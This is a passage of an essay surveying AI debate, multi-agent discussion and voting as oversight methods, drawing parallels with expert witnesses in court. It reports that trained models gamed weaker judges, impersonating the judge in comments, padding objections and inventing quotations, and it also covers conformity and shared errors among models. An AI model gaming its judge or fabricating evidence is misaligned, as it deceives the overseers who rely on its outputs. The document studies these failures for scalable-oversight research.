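| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

Most of these models already knew most of the answers, so they had little to learn from a debate, and half of what they read defended a falsehood. After the debates, Gemma, the smallest model in the table, did no better than guessing. The researchers also told some judges to start with a true or a false belief. Debate made Claude Sonnet 4 slightly more accurate when it started with the true belief and less accurate when it started with the false one, much as mixed evidence polarised supporters and opponents of the death penalty. But debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5 to 20.2 per cent when it started with the false belief.

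In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used questions that their judges usually could not answer on their own. From three sets of very difficult multiple-choice questions, they kept 620 on which two strong models disagreed and one of them was right. The judges were two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. On average, they were right 19.6 per cent of the time when answering alone and 49.2 per cent of the time after a debate.

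Tossing a coin to choose between the two debaters would have produced about as large a gain, because it would have been right 50 per cent of the time. The debates showed the judges which two answers to consider but, on average, didn't help them tell which was right. The judges did better when they read the two models' arguments without any exchange between the models, choosing correctly 57.0 per cent of the time. In one set of debates on Humanity's Last Exam, an especially hard collection of questions, GPT-4o-mini was right only 32.6 per cent of the time. Boudreau and McCubbins had found something similar when people faced hard problems.

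### What a useful critic needs

The best account so far of when debate helps is Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026). They used programming problems and visual puzzles whose answers a computer can check. One model proposed a solution and argued for it. A second model, the critic, decided for itself whether to agree, so it was less of an advocate than most debaters. A weaker judge saw the problem, the solution and the arguments, and decided whether the solution was correct.

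Elasky and colleagues tried five pairings of debater and judge. Debate beat consultancy in three of them, by 7 to 16 points on a 100-point score that gives equal weight to how well the judge assessed correct and incorrect solutions. It made no difference in the other two.

A judge can raise this kind of score just by approving fewer solutions, but in the three successful pairings, judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions without rejecting many more of the right ones. The critic had made them better at telling right solutions from wrong ones, whereas the opposing experts in Levett and Kovera's experiment had only made jurors more doubtful.

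In the successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objection instead of testing it. In one of these, which used OpenAI's gpt-oss models, the judge had worked through the problem itself in 67 to 82 per cent of the correct verdicts it reached after hearing only a consultant. With a critic present, that fell to between 16 and 31 per cent, so adding an expert can make a lay judge do less thinking.

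Five pairings are too few to separate the effects of these two conditions from those of general ability, since the successful pairings also used the more capable models. The same researchers later added mathematics problems and concluded, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, that a judge needs a minimum level of ability to benefit from debate at all.

Rebuttals rarely changed the verdict. In the successful pairings, judges decided 94 to 99 per cent of cases the same way whether they read the whole exchange or only the opening statements. If this applied to courts, much of the value of a joint session would come from each expert's first response to the other's opinion.

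### Training models against a judge

In most of these experiments, researchers did not train the models to win. Irving and his colleagues proposed using the judge's verdicts as a training signal, which gives the models many thousands of chances to discover what fools the judge. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model learns to earn a high score without doing the task well.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve competition mathematics problems. A weaker Gemini model judged each solution, and the trained model received a higher reward when the judge approved. The researchers used the known answers only to monitor training. In the debate version, the same model also learned to act as a critic, and in that role it received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution.

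Without the critic, the model quickly learned to fool the judge by inserting comments that impersonated it. By 30 per cent of the way through training, it did this about 90 per cent of the time. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent without it, and stayed near the peak. Training directly on the known answers reached 77.3 per cent. Staying near the peak matters more than the small gain in peak accuracy, because without known answers nobody could tell when to stop training.

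Less encouragingly, training made the critic aggressive and nitpicking whatever its instructions. The researchers told one version to confirm correct solutions and criticise only real flaws, and another to make the strongest case against the solution. Both behaved the same way because training rewarded them only for getting solutions rejected. Experts' codes of conduct have a similar weakness, since the parties still choose and pay the experts.

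Critics also learned to mislead the judge. In early trials without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate. A limit of up to 150 words stopped this but left less room to explain a subtle error. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution, and the judge often accepted them. Letting the other model reply offset much of the damage. Rebuttals may therefore matter more when critics have learned to mislead through training than they did in Elasky's experiments.

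A computer can check the final answer to a mathematics problem. In a post about the experiment, Brown-Cohen and Kenton point out that much of what people want from AI is fuzzier, such as code that is easy to maintain as well as able to pass its tests. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find it harder to tell sound arguments from merely plausible ones on such tasks.

### Flaws that neither side can find

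Even a careful judge can reach the wrong verdict if the honest debater cannot find the flaw in its opponent's argument. Suppose a debater presents a 100-step argument for a false conclusion. One step is wrong, but finding it would take more computation than either model has. The opponent may correctly report that the conclusion is false and still be unable to show where the argument fails. If it challenges a step at random, the judge will find that step sound 99 times out of 100, and the dishonest debater will win.

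Beth Barnes described this obfuscated arguments problem in 2020. It undermines the original case for debate because, in such arguments, a lie is easier to defend than to expose. The dishonest debater does not need to know where the flaw is.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, respond by making the opponent's task easier. One model, the prover, breaks its argument into steps. The other, the estimator, estimates how likely each step is to be correct and doesn't have to find the wrong one. The prover can then dispute an estimate, and the debate continues on that step.

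In a simplified version of the example, the estimator gives each of the 100 steps a 99 per cent chance of being correct. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them are correct is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent, so the argument no longer establishes its conclusion. The prover would have to show that the estimates are too low, which it cannot do if it knows no better than the estimator which step is wrong.

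The same arithmetic can hurt an honest prover. If all 100 steps are correct but an estimator takes one percentage point off each, the conclusion falls to 37 per cent, and the prover may struggle to show that a step rated 99 per cent should have been rated 100. The guarantee therefore covers only stable arguments, in which small errors about individual steps do not change the conclusion much. An argument based on several independent measurements might be stable, while a long chain in which every step must hold might not. According to the summary of the result in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), an honest debater with a stable argument can win with about as much computing power as a dishonest one.

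*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) notes the further limit that the guarantee holds on average but not for every question, and proposes another protocol with a worst-case guarantee. Both guarantees are mathematical results about idealised debaters, and the experiments with people and language models described above used neither protocol. An overseer could still borrow the idea of asking a critic how sure it is of each step, as well as where the error lies. An engineer who found nothing wrong with the stated depth of the wall's foundations might still have thought it only 80 per cent likely to be correct, giving the judge a reason to ask about it.

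## AI models that confer before they answer

AI models can confer much as expert witnesses do, instead of defending assigned answers. Each model answers alone, reads the others' answers, and then decides whether to change its own. This usually gives better answers than asking one model once. But most of the improvement comes from having several answers to count, and a vote without discussion usually does about as well.

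### The basic procedure

Yilun Du and colleagues described an early version in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023). Several copies of a model answer the same question separately. Each copy then receives the others' answers and reasoning and gives an updated answer. After a few rounds, the majority answer becomes the group's answer. This method beat a single model on six tests of reasoning and factual knowledge. Researchers usually call it multi-agent debate, although the models have no assigned sides and no judge to persuade.

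Suppose three models read the evidence about the cracked wall. Two blame the trench and one blames the tree. If the third model points out that the clay was dry only near the tree, the other two may switch to blaming the tree. Or the third model may give in without mentioning the clay, and the group will blame the trench.

A vote on the first answers would have blamed the trench either way. So to show that discussion helps, researchers have to compare it with a vote, not just with a single model. A fair comparison also gives both methods the same amount of computing. If three models answer three times each in a discussion, the comparison should be a vote among nine separate answers.

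### Discussion compared with voting

Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, made this comparison with 23 fairly small open-weight models, which anyone can download. These are the average percentages of correct answers:

| Questions | One model | Three copies, three rounds | Nine separate answers and a vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2 | 91.5 | 90.6 |
| School maths problems | 87.9 | 91.2 | 91.0 |
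| Academic subjects | 69.9 | 76.5 | 76.8 |
| Common sense | 72.6 | 78.3 | 80.6 |

Discussion and voting were statistically indistinguishable except on the common-sense questions, where voting did better. Discussion also used 3.4 times as many tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write), because each copy had to reread the others' answers every round.

Discussion also did no better than voting when the groups combined different models. In 80 teams of three different models, discussion produced the right answer 88.4 per cent of the time, compared with 89.4 per cent for a vote among the same models' separate answers. Ferreira and colleagues also tried to create variety by giving each copy of a model a personality, such as a Zen master who speaks in koans. This made the models less accurate, and teams with three nearly identical personalities lost the most accuracy.

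Extra rounds of discussion rarely helped. In ten of the mixed teams, accuracy rose from 84.6 to 87.2 per cent after the first exchange and then stayed flat through five rounds. Some models also wrote so much that the transcript filled the space available for their input and output, and they returned blank answers. Until the researchers fixed this, discussion seemed almost two percentage points less accurate than voting.

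In *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025), longer discussions made answers worse. Five copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, averaged 73.8 per cent on seven tests after two rounds of discussion and 70.5 per cent after five. A vote on their first answers scored 76.9 per cent with much less computing. Its advantage over two rounds of discussion came entirely from the arithmetic test, on which voting scored 99 per cent and discussion 76. On the other six tests, the averages were almost identical. With a second model, Llama 3.1 8B, voting was about 2.5 points ahead on those six.

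Choi and colleagues also explain mathematically why discussion adds so little. Suppose each model keeps a tally of three points for the right answer and two for a wrong one, so it answers correctly 60 per cent of the time. It then reads answers from five models with the same tally and adds a point to whichever answer each one gives. On average three of the five are right, which brings the tally to six points against four, still 60 per cent. A single discussion may raise or lower a model's belief in the right answer, but the average belief stays the same.

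This calculation assumes that models count answers without weighing the reasons for them. If they could recognise a better argument, right answers would earn more points and discussion would help. Ferreira and colleagues found that models corrected a wrong answer in 7.6 per cent of cases and abandoned a right one in 4.0 per cent. But most of the first answers were right, so models that only followed the majority could have produced a similar pattern.

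Discussion has improved models' answers on some tasks. Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, put small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in a chat room and told them to try to reach a consensus within ten rounds of short messages. The models estimated how many discs were in a jar, rated scientific papers, looked for sabotage in records of another AI system's work, and forecast results at the 2026 football World Cup. On all four tasks, the consensus was more accurate than the average of the three models' first answers. In the sabotage task, discussion improved the ratings of 19 of the 25 records that contained sabotage, without making the models noticeably more suspicious of harmless records.

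The researchers also tried groups of three copies of one model on the first two tasks, and these groups gained nothing from discussion. This suggests that discussion helps only when the models have different knowledge or detect different things.

These results may be compatible with those of Ferreira and colleagues. One bad estimate skews an average of three, while models that confer can settle on the better estimates. A vote ignores a lone wrong answer, so it is harder to improve on. Reaching a consensus also took more computing than averaging three answers. Even at equal computing, voting does not always do better than discussion. In *MADIAVE* (2025), discussion between copies of GPT-4o scored 87.9 per cent on a task that involved inferring unstated attributes, while a vote among ten separate answers scored 86.7.

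In the chat-room experiment, the best single model beat the group on three of the four tasks. That model was Google's on two of those tasks and Anthropic's on the third, so an overseer could not have known beforehand which one to trust.

### Giving way to a wrong majority

In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) found that discussion could make a group much less accurate. They used three models of very different ability, which were, from strongest to weakest, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Groups of three answered 100 questions, discussed them for two rounds and then voted. The researchers repeated this five times. The table shows the percentage of multiple-choice questions about academic subjects that the groups answered correctly.

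| Group | Vote before discussion | Vote after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o-mini | 81.4 | 82.2 |
| One of each model | 57.8 | 63.4 |
| One GPT-4o-mini, two Mistral | 65.8 | 58.8 |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 51.8 | 43.6 |
| One Llama, two Mistral | 40.0 | 28.0 |

With four options per question, guessing would score 25 per cent, so the last group did barely better than chance after discussion. Across the experiment, models changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. They were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other model agreed with them. Wynn and colleagues told the models they would earn a payoff for each correct answer, but this did not reduce the number of right answers the models abandoned.

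A model may abandon a correct answer without being given any argument against it. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) had a model answer a multiple-choice question alone, then showed it six messages they had written themselves. Suppose the model correctly chooses C. It then reads that Mary goes with B, that Jack thinks the answer is B, that a third participant is leaning toward B, and so on, with no reasons given. When the researchers ask the question again, the model answers B.

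Qwen2.5-7B abandoned its right answer in 95.5 per cent of such cases, and Gemma-2-9B in 18.4 per cent. The four small models in the experiment averaged 62.9 per cent, compared with 15.6 per cent when three messages gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. Unanimous support for the right answer had a smaller effect, raising the share of wrong answers that models corrected from 32.7 to 51.5 per cent. This is probably partly because the questions a model first gets wrong tend to be harder.

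Status had a smaller effect. When the six messages were divided, giving one participant a title such as "team leader" raised the share of right answers that models abandoned from 15.6 to 20.6 per cent.

The evidence is mixed on whether messages do more good when they include reasons. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) examined 487 cases in which a model adopted another's answer after reading its reasoning. The model went from right to wrong in 166 cases and from wrong to right in 146. In the other 175, it was wrong both before and after.

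A model may also decide to change its answer before it writes its reasons for doing so. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) tested this by making Qwen3.5-9B answer immediately after reading other models' messages, without writing any reasoning. In 65 per cent of the cases where the model later changed its answer, its immediate answer was already the new one. When it reconsidered a question without reading other models' messages, the figure was 22 per cent. English courts ask experts who change their opinion to explain why, but a similar explanation from a model might not describe what changed its answer.

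Larger models are better at resisting a wrong majority. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) tested models against seven peers and varied how many of them supported the right answer. When none did, the largest models went along with the wrong answer 7.1 per cent of the time and the smallest 27.8 per cent. Each additional peer who supported the right answer made the large models less likely to give in. One such peer did not help the small models, which held out reliably only when the peers supporting the right answer approached a majority. A lone model with a good objection may therefore need to be fairly capable to maintain it.

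Speaking order matters when models answer in turn. In *When Order Matters* (2026), a strong model held a discussion with two weak ones. When the strong model spoke first rather than last, its influence on the final answer was 21 percentage points greater and the group was more accurate. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), the first speaker shifted the other models' attitudes in the early rounds, but those attitudes had evened out by the end. Du's procedure removes part of the problem by having every model answer before it reads anything from the others. Courts do the same when they require experts to write separate reports before they meet.

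Discussion can also lead models to the right answer when a vote on their first answers would have failed. *MAD-Fact* (2025) describes a case in which three models, playing a member of the public, a scientist and a news author, all began with the wrong answer. The "public" model reconsidered in the second round, and the group eventually reached the right one. In another case in the paper, two models corrected a third, but a vote would also have worked because the majority had been right from the start.

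### Shared mistakes

Three models that agree provide strong evidence only if they tend to make different mistakes. If they learned from similar text, they may all have absorbed the same error, and then neither a vote nor a discussion is likely to expose it. Researchers call such mistakes correlated errors. (Models could also collude deliberately to mislead an overseer, which is a separate danger.)

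In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on a set of four-option questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Had they picked among the three wrong options at random, they would have matched a third of the time. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

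Voting can be less accurate than relying on one good model when models make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4 per cent of questions, but the vote often went to a wrong one.

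Another measure corrects for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Suppose two models are each right 90 per cent of the time. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be right on 81 per cent of questions and both wrong on 1 per cent, so they would match on 82 per cent. If they match on 91 per cent, which is halfway between 82 and 100, their similarity is 0.5. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, refined this measure so that two different wrong answers count as a disagreement. They compared 130 models and found that the mistakes of more capable models were more alike.

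*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) estimates how much independent evidence a group of models provides. If *n* models have an average error correlation of *r*, they provide about as much evidence as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent models. In the paper's test, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judged which of two responses was better. Each was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. The three therefore provided as much evidence as 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4, independent judges.

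Some of that correlation may come from mistakes in the answer key. If the key is wrong, every model that gives the right answer appears to make the same error. This matters most for very accurate models, because a few mistakes in the key can make up a large share of their apparent errors. Hossain and colleagues found that adding random mistakes to the key barely changed their estimate for ten weaker models, but those models made far more errors of their own.

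An average correlation between pairs can also understate how often all the models fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models from 21 companies the same 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of them, or 5.2 per cent, more than twice the rate that the correlations between pairs predicted. Seventeen problems are too few for a precise estimate of that rate. When every model is wrong, no vote can produce the right answer, and only a discussion in which some model finds a new answer could help.

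Human experts share blind spots too, but perhaps fewer than AI models do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cited a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. Those people were answering different questions, so the size of the gap is uncertain. They were also crowd forecasters, and two engineers with the same training might make more similar errors.

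Using models from different companies seems to help only a little. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company shared somewhat more errors. Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference on one test, with an average correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between three versions of Google's Gemini. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on rough numerical estimates and found that models from the same family were not clearly more alike than models from different families.

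A difference in ability reduced the overlap much more. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.07 between a leading model and a weaker open-weight one. But independence helps only if the added models are accurate enough. Together, six leading and five weaker models were worth about 3.8 independent judges, yet their majority vote was right 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 93.3 per cent for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

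### Judges that share the models' mistakes

Shared mistakes also affect a model that judges other models' answers. If the judge makes the same mistake as the model it is assessing, it will mark the wrong answer as right. This can look like favouritism even if the answers are anonymous.

Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of 39 models without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B judged 71 per cent of a smaller Qwen model's answers to be correct, although that model had scored 41 per cent on a multiple-choice version of the test. It judged 67 per cent of the answers from Llama-3.1-70B to be correct, compared with a multiple-choice score of 51 per cent. All nine judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers allowed for differences in accuracy. The researchers did not vary similarity directly, so something else that similar models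 share, such as style, might explain part of the effect.

Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overrated weaker models, especially those from the same company. They also underrated stronger models, because a judge that has the wrong answer will reject the right one. The second error matters more when a weaker model oversees stronger ones, and choosing a judge from another company does not solve it. An overseer would need to test the judge on questions with known answers to see which mistakes the judge shares with the models.

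### Reporting what the models still dispute

Most discussions between models do not produce anything like a joint statement. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a survey of the field, defines the last step as turning the models' positions into "a single, unified final response", for example by voting, averaging or reaching a consensus. A person who sees only that response cannot tell whether the models agreed from the start or one of them dropped a good objection.

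A program could instead give the person a list of agreed and disputed points. There seems to be little research on whether this helps. The experiments on discussion described here measured whether the group's answer was right, not whether a person made a better decision after reading about the remaining disagreements.

Such a list would also need more than the models' own reports of whether they agree. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, had groups of two or three models discuss 50 questions about political and social issues. When he told them to seek common ground, they reported strong agreement in 71 to 96 per cent of replies, depending on the group. When he told them to challenge each other, the figure fell to between 10 and 19 per cent. Yet in more than 90 per cent of cases, a model's final choice was the same as its first, so the instructions had mostly changed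 how much agreement the models expressed.

These were matters of opinion, and models may move further on questions of fact. In the chat-room experiment on sabotage, where the models were told to reach a consensus, 417 of the 447 private ratings they gave afterwards matched the group's rating exactly. In both experiments, recording each model's answer before and after the discussion showed what had changed. A list based on those answers would be more informative than one based on whether the models say they agree.

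If the models made the same mistake, even an accurate list would show it as an agreed point, as the engineers' statement did with the depth of the foundations. Adding a third or fourth model that relied on the same house plans would make the point look more certain without making it more likely to be true.

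## A joint-statement procedure for AI models, worked through step by step

No one seems to have published a proposal for AI models to follow the whole court sequence of separate reports, conferral, a joint statement and joint questioning. But researchers have tested several of these steps, and a worked example can show how they might fit together and where they might fail.

### What others have proposed

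*Parallels Between AI Safety by Debate and Evidence Law* suggested borrowing from the rules of evidence, which keep some relevant material from jurors because it is likely to mislead them. Developers could train AI debaters not to use arguments likely to mislead the judge, or have a mediator remove those arguments before the judge sees the debate. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* considered the inquisitorial system, in which a neutral magistrate looks for the truth. It pointed out that an AI magistrate would need an incentive to seek the truth, and creating that incentive is the problem debate is meant to solve.

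A US committee's *Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) would hold some machine-generated evidence to the standards that apply to human experts.

*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) tests a court-like procedure called the "Tribunal", in which two models propose quotations for and against a claim. An auditor then judges each quotation without knowing which model proposed it or which side it was meant to support. Using the Tribunal's verdict whenever it reached one raised a small model's score from 186 to 195 out of 300 claims. But asking the same model five times and taking a majority vote scored 196 at a similar cost, so a new procedure should have to beat this simple alternative.

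The closest existing method is disagreement resolution, which Jiang and colleagues based on mediation rather than court practice. Two models that have given different answers confer to find the point on which their disagreement depends. In each of up to five turns, a model can keep its answer or adopt the other's. A weaker judge then reads the transcript and rules. The judge cannot ask questions, and the method does not check answers that the models agreed on from the start.

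### The task

Suppose an insurer receives a technical report on the house with the cracked wall. A case handler with no engineering training acts as the lay judge and has an hour to decide which parts to believe. She divides the report into 100 claims that are each either true or false, such as "The foundations are one metre deep", and asks two AI models to review them as the experts.

Each model gets 10 of the 100 claims wrong. The numbers in this example are illustrative unless they come from a named study.

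### Separate, sealed reviews

Each model first reviews all the claims alone. For each claim, it records a verdict, the evidence for that verdict, and whether it checked the evidence or took it on trust. A program stores the answers before either model can read the other's. Courts also require separate reports, and the experiments on conformity give a good reason to follow that practice.

Both models get the same neutral instructions. In court, opposing sides hire the two engineers, but the models don't have to represent a side. This should remove one source of allegiance, although a model's answers may still lean towards what the user seems to want to hear.

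The instructions also shouldn't state how many false claims to expect. In *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026), telling GPT-5.4 how many errors a text contained raised its score for reporting the right number from 0.58 to 0.99. Its score for matching the actual corrections stayed at 0.20, so the model had adjusted its count without getting better at finding the errors. The handler should also record the exact prompts and model versions, because someone may later need to challenge them. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) compares the choice of model to an expert witness's choice of scientific instrument.

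Unlike a human expert, a model can review the report again with no memory of its first attempt. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) argues that new AI instances are cheap enough to allow forms of checking that human staff cannot provide. The handler could run each model five times, with the claims in a different order each time, and treat a claim as disputed if any model's verdict on it changes.

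Asking a model the same question repeatedly can expose unstable answers, but it won't expose a mistake the model makes consistently. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed tests in which 53 people put each question to a model 50 times. On most graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, gave the same answer at least 80 per cent of the time. Those consistent answers were wrong 48 per cent of the time.

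The handler also has to choose which models to use. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* suggests using two copies of one model so that the opponents are equally skilled. But the copies would also miss most of the same errors. Two different models might expose more of each other's errors, though the more persuasive one could dominate.

The number of errors the two models expose depends on how many they share. When both are wrong about a true-or-false claim, they always agree. If their errors are independent, they will dispute about 18 claims and agree on about 82, including one that both get wrong. A handler who rules correctly on every dispute will be left with only that error.

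Now suppose the models share six of their 10 errors. Each has four errors of its own, so they disagree on only eight claims. They agree on the other 92, including the six they both got wrong, so those six errors would remain even if all eight disputes were resolved correctly.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for this overlap. If two models have error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have a correlation of *ρ*, the share of claims on which both are wrong is

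*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

When both error rates are 0.1, this becomes 0.01 + 0.09*ρ*. Six shared errors in 100 claims therefore mean a correlation of about 0.56, the same as Hossain and colleagues found among three leading models. Gorbett and colleagues' own tests gave lower averages, between 0.25 and 0.42. At a correlation of 0.3, the two models in the example would share three or four errors.

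### Logged conferral

The models then read each other's answers on the disputed claims. For each claim, a model may keep or change its verdict, but it must quote the evidence for its decision. The program logs every message and change.

Human experts confer in private so that they can speak freely. A model has no career to lose and no client to disappoint, so a full log of its discussions might inhibit it less than it would a human expert. This is conjecture, and training could still teach a model to write whatever pleases the people who read its logs.

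A program could also search the log for objections that never reached the joint statement. *ProReviewer* (2026) describes a similar omission by an AI reviewer of scientific papers, which sometimes recorded an error in its working log and then left it out of the final review. But the search would find only what the models wrote down, and a model's written reason for changing its answer may not be the real one.

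Suppose one of the models is too accommodating and gives way on half of the eight disputes. It was wrong on four of them and right on the other four, and it gives way on two of each. It has corrected two of its errors and made two new ones. The table compares the three situations:

| Situation | Disputed claims | Agreed claims | Agreed but wrong | Errors left after perfect rulings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
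| Independent errors | 18 | 82 | 1 | 1 |
| Six shared errors | 8 | 92 | 6 | 6 |
| Six shared errors, and one model gives way on half the disputes | 4 | 96 | 8 | 8 |

The list of disputes gets shorter from each row to the next, while the final result gets worse. A shorter list is better only if the models settled the missing disputes correctly, so a handler who saw only that they had reduced eight disputes to four might wrongly think they had done well.

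Real lay judges make mistakes, so the comparison has to include those too. If the handler is right on three-quarters of the disputes, she ends with eight errors when the models don't confer (six that the models agreed on and two from her rulings) and nine when they do (eight that the models agreed on and one from her rulings). If she is right on only half, she ends with ten errors either way. In general, conferral reduces the final error count only if the models settle disputes correctly more often than the judge would have.

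Jiang and colleagues' results can be read as a test of this condition. Their models ended up agreeing on at least 96 per cent of the questions they had first disputed. One of the judges, GPT-4o-mini, accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases, so its accuracy depended almost entirely on whether the agreed answers were correct. After the models conferred, the weak judges were right 62.1 per cent of the time on average, about five percentage points better than with separate reports and 13 points better than after a debate.

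The average combines very different results from the two pairs of models. With GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking, conferral beat separate reports by 67.6 per cent to 54.6. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, separate reports did slightly better, by 59.3 to 56.5. GPT-4o switched answers in 86 per cent of its moves, and more than two-fifths of those switches were from right to wrong. Always accepting the stronger model's first answer would have been right 64.6 per cent of the time, more than conferral achieved, but an overseer would have needed to know which model was stronger. Conferral's advantage over debate also disappeared with more capable judges, who did about three points better after a debate than after conferral.

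The models' stated confidence would not have helped the judge spot wrong agreements. Jiang and colleagues had the models rate their confidence as low, medium or high, and scored the ratings against the outcomes. GLM-4.6's scores imply that it reported high confidence in more than 90% of its moves, whether it was right or wrong.

Other procedures can also produce agreement without accuracy. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) rewrote the contested parts of scoring guidelines that AI judges interpreted differently. On one of its three tests, the judges then agreed more with each other, but not more with human experts. The STEPS Centre, a British research centre, similarly warns that joint sessions of court experts could narrow a debate if their purpose is saving money or "funnelling consensus".

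When a model changes its verdict, a fresh copy of it could help show whether the cause was a good argument or social pressure. The program would give the claim and the quoted evidence to a copy that has not seen the other model's opinion. If the copy does not accept the claim, the claim goes back on the list of disputes. *Beyond Answer Voting* (2026) uses a related check on conflicting lines of reasoning, in which a verifier works out the disputed fact for itself before comparing the two quoted claims, and does not see which final answer got more votes. Using a fresh copy to check verdict changes made during conferral is still untested.

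### A joint statement with reasons

In court, an expert who drafts the joint statement can gain a good deal of control over it. Here neither model needs to draft it, because a program can assemble it from the recorded answers. Part of the statement might look like this:

| Claim | Model A | Model B | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The foundations are one metre deep | True | True | Both rely on the house plans | Agreed; nobody has measured |
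| The corner has dropped 15 mm | True | True | Two separate surveys | Agreed on separate evidence |
| The regulations allow the spacing of the trench supports | True, then false | False | The regulation covers only trenches up to a metre deep | Agreed after a change |
| The tree dried the clay under the house | True | False | Soil sample; rainfall records | Disputed |

Experts in English courts have to give reasons only for their disagreements. The models should give reasons for every claim, because the handler needs the reasons on the first two lines to see that one agreement is much weaker than the other. Writing 92 extra explanations would be tedious and expensive for two engineers but costs little with models. The handler doesn't have to read them all, since the program can sort the claims by status.

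The program can also check that each quotation appears in the source, as Pavlíček and colleagues' Tribunal does. This would catch an invented regulation but not a real one that the model has misunderstood.

Vague wording is harder to catch. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues) describes experiments at OpenAI in 2019 in which people played AI debaters arguing about tricky physics problems. A debater defending a wrong answer could use an ambiguous phrase and later claim to have meant whatever was most convenient, so the researchers let the opponent question several copies of the debater that could not communicate with each other. If the debater had been vague, the copies would tend to give inconsistent answers, which the opponent could show to the judge.

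The same method could test the ambiguous agreement that movement in the clay caused the crack. The program would ask fresh copies of both models which way the clay moved and why, and move the claim to the list of disputes if their answers differed. This is a reasonable extension of what Barnes and colleagues did, but they were trying to expose a dishonest opponent, not a misunderstanding between two honest experts.

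### Auditing the agreed points

The handler now checks some agreed claims against evidence from outside the models, for example by asking a surveyor to dig down to the foundations. Courts do not routinely do this. *LLM-Assisted Review Prioritization for German Statutory Health Insurance Websites* (2026) supports checking agreed claims. In its procedure, disagreements between two models help decide what specialists look at, but agreement "cannot close a case" because both models may share an error or lack the same source.

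A small random audit can easily miss the problem. If the handler checks 10 of the 92 agreed claims, the chance of finding at least one of the six errors is

1 − (82/92 × 81/91 × 80/90 × 79/89 × 78/88 × 77/87),

or about 51 per cent. A clean audit is therefore almost as likely as not, even though six claims are wrong. To have a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one error, she would need to check 29 claims. And finding one isn't the same as finding all six. An audit of 10 claims will correct 0.65 errors on average, so its main use is as a warning. If she finds an error, she has good reason to check other claims that rest on the same source.

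The handler should first audit the agreements that followed a change of verdict. In the example where one model gave way on four disputes, two of the four resulting agreements are wrong, compared with six of the other 92. Checking those four would find both new errors, but would leave her no better off than without conferral. Suppose that ruling on a dispute and auditing a claim each take three minutes. Without conferral, she can rule on eight disputes and audit 10 claims at random in 54 minutes. With it, she can rule on four disputes, audit the four changed claims and audit 10 others in the same time. If she makes no mistakes, she can expect about 5.3 errors to remain either way. Conferral is therefore worth including only if it improves the models' answers or makes her own rulings quicker or more accurate.

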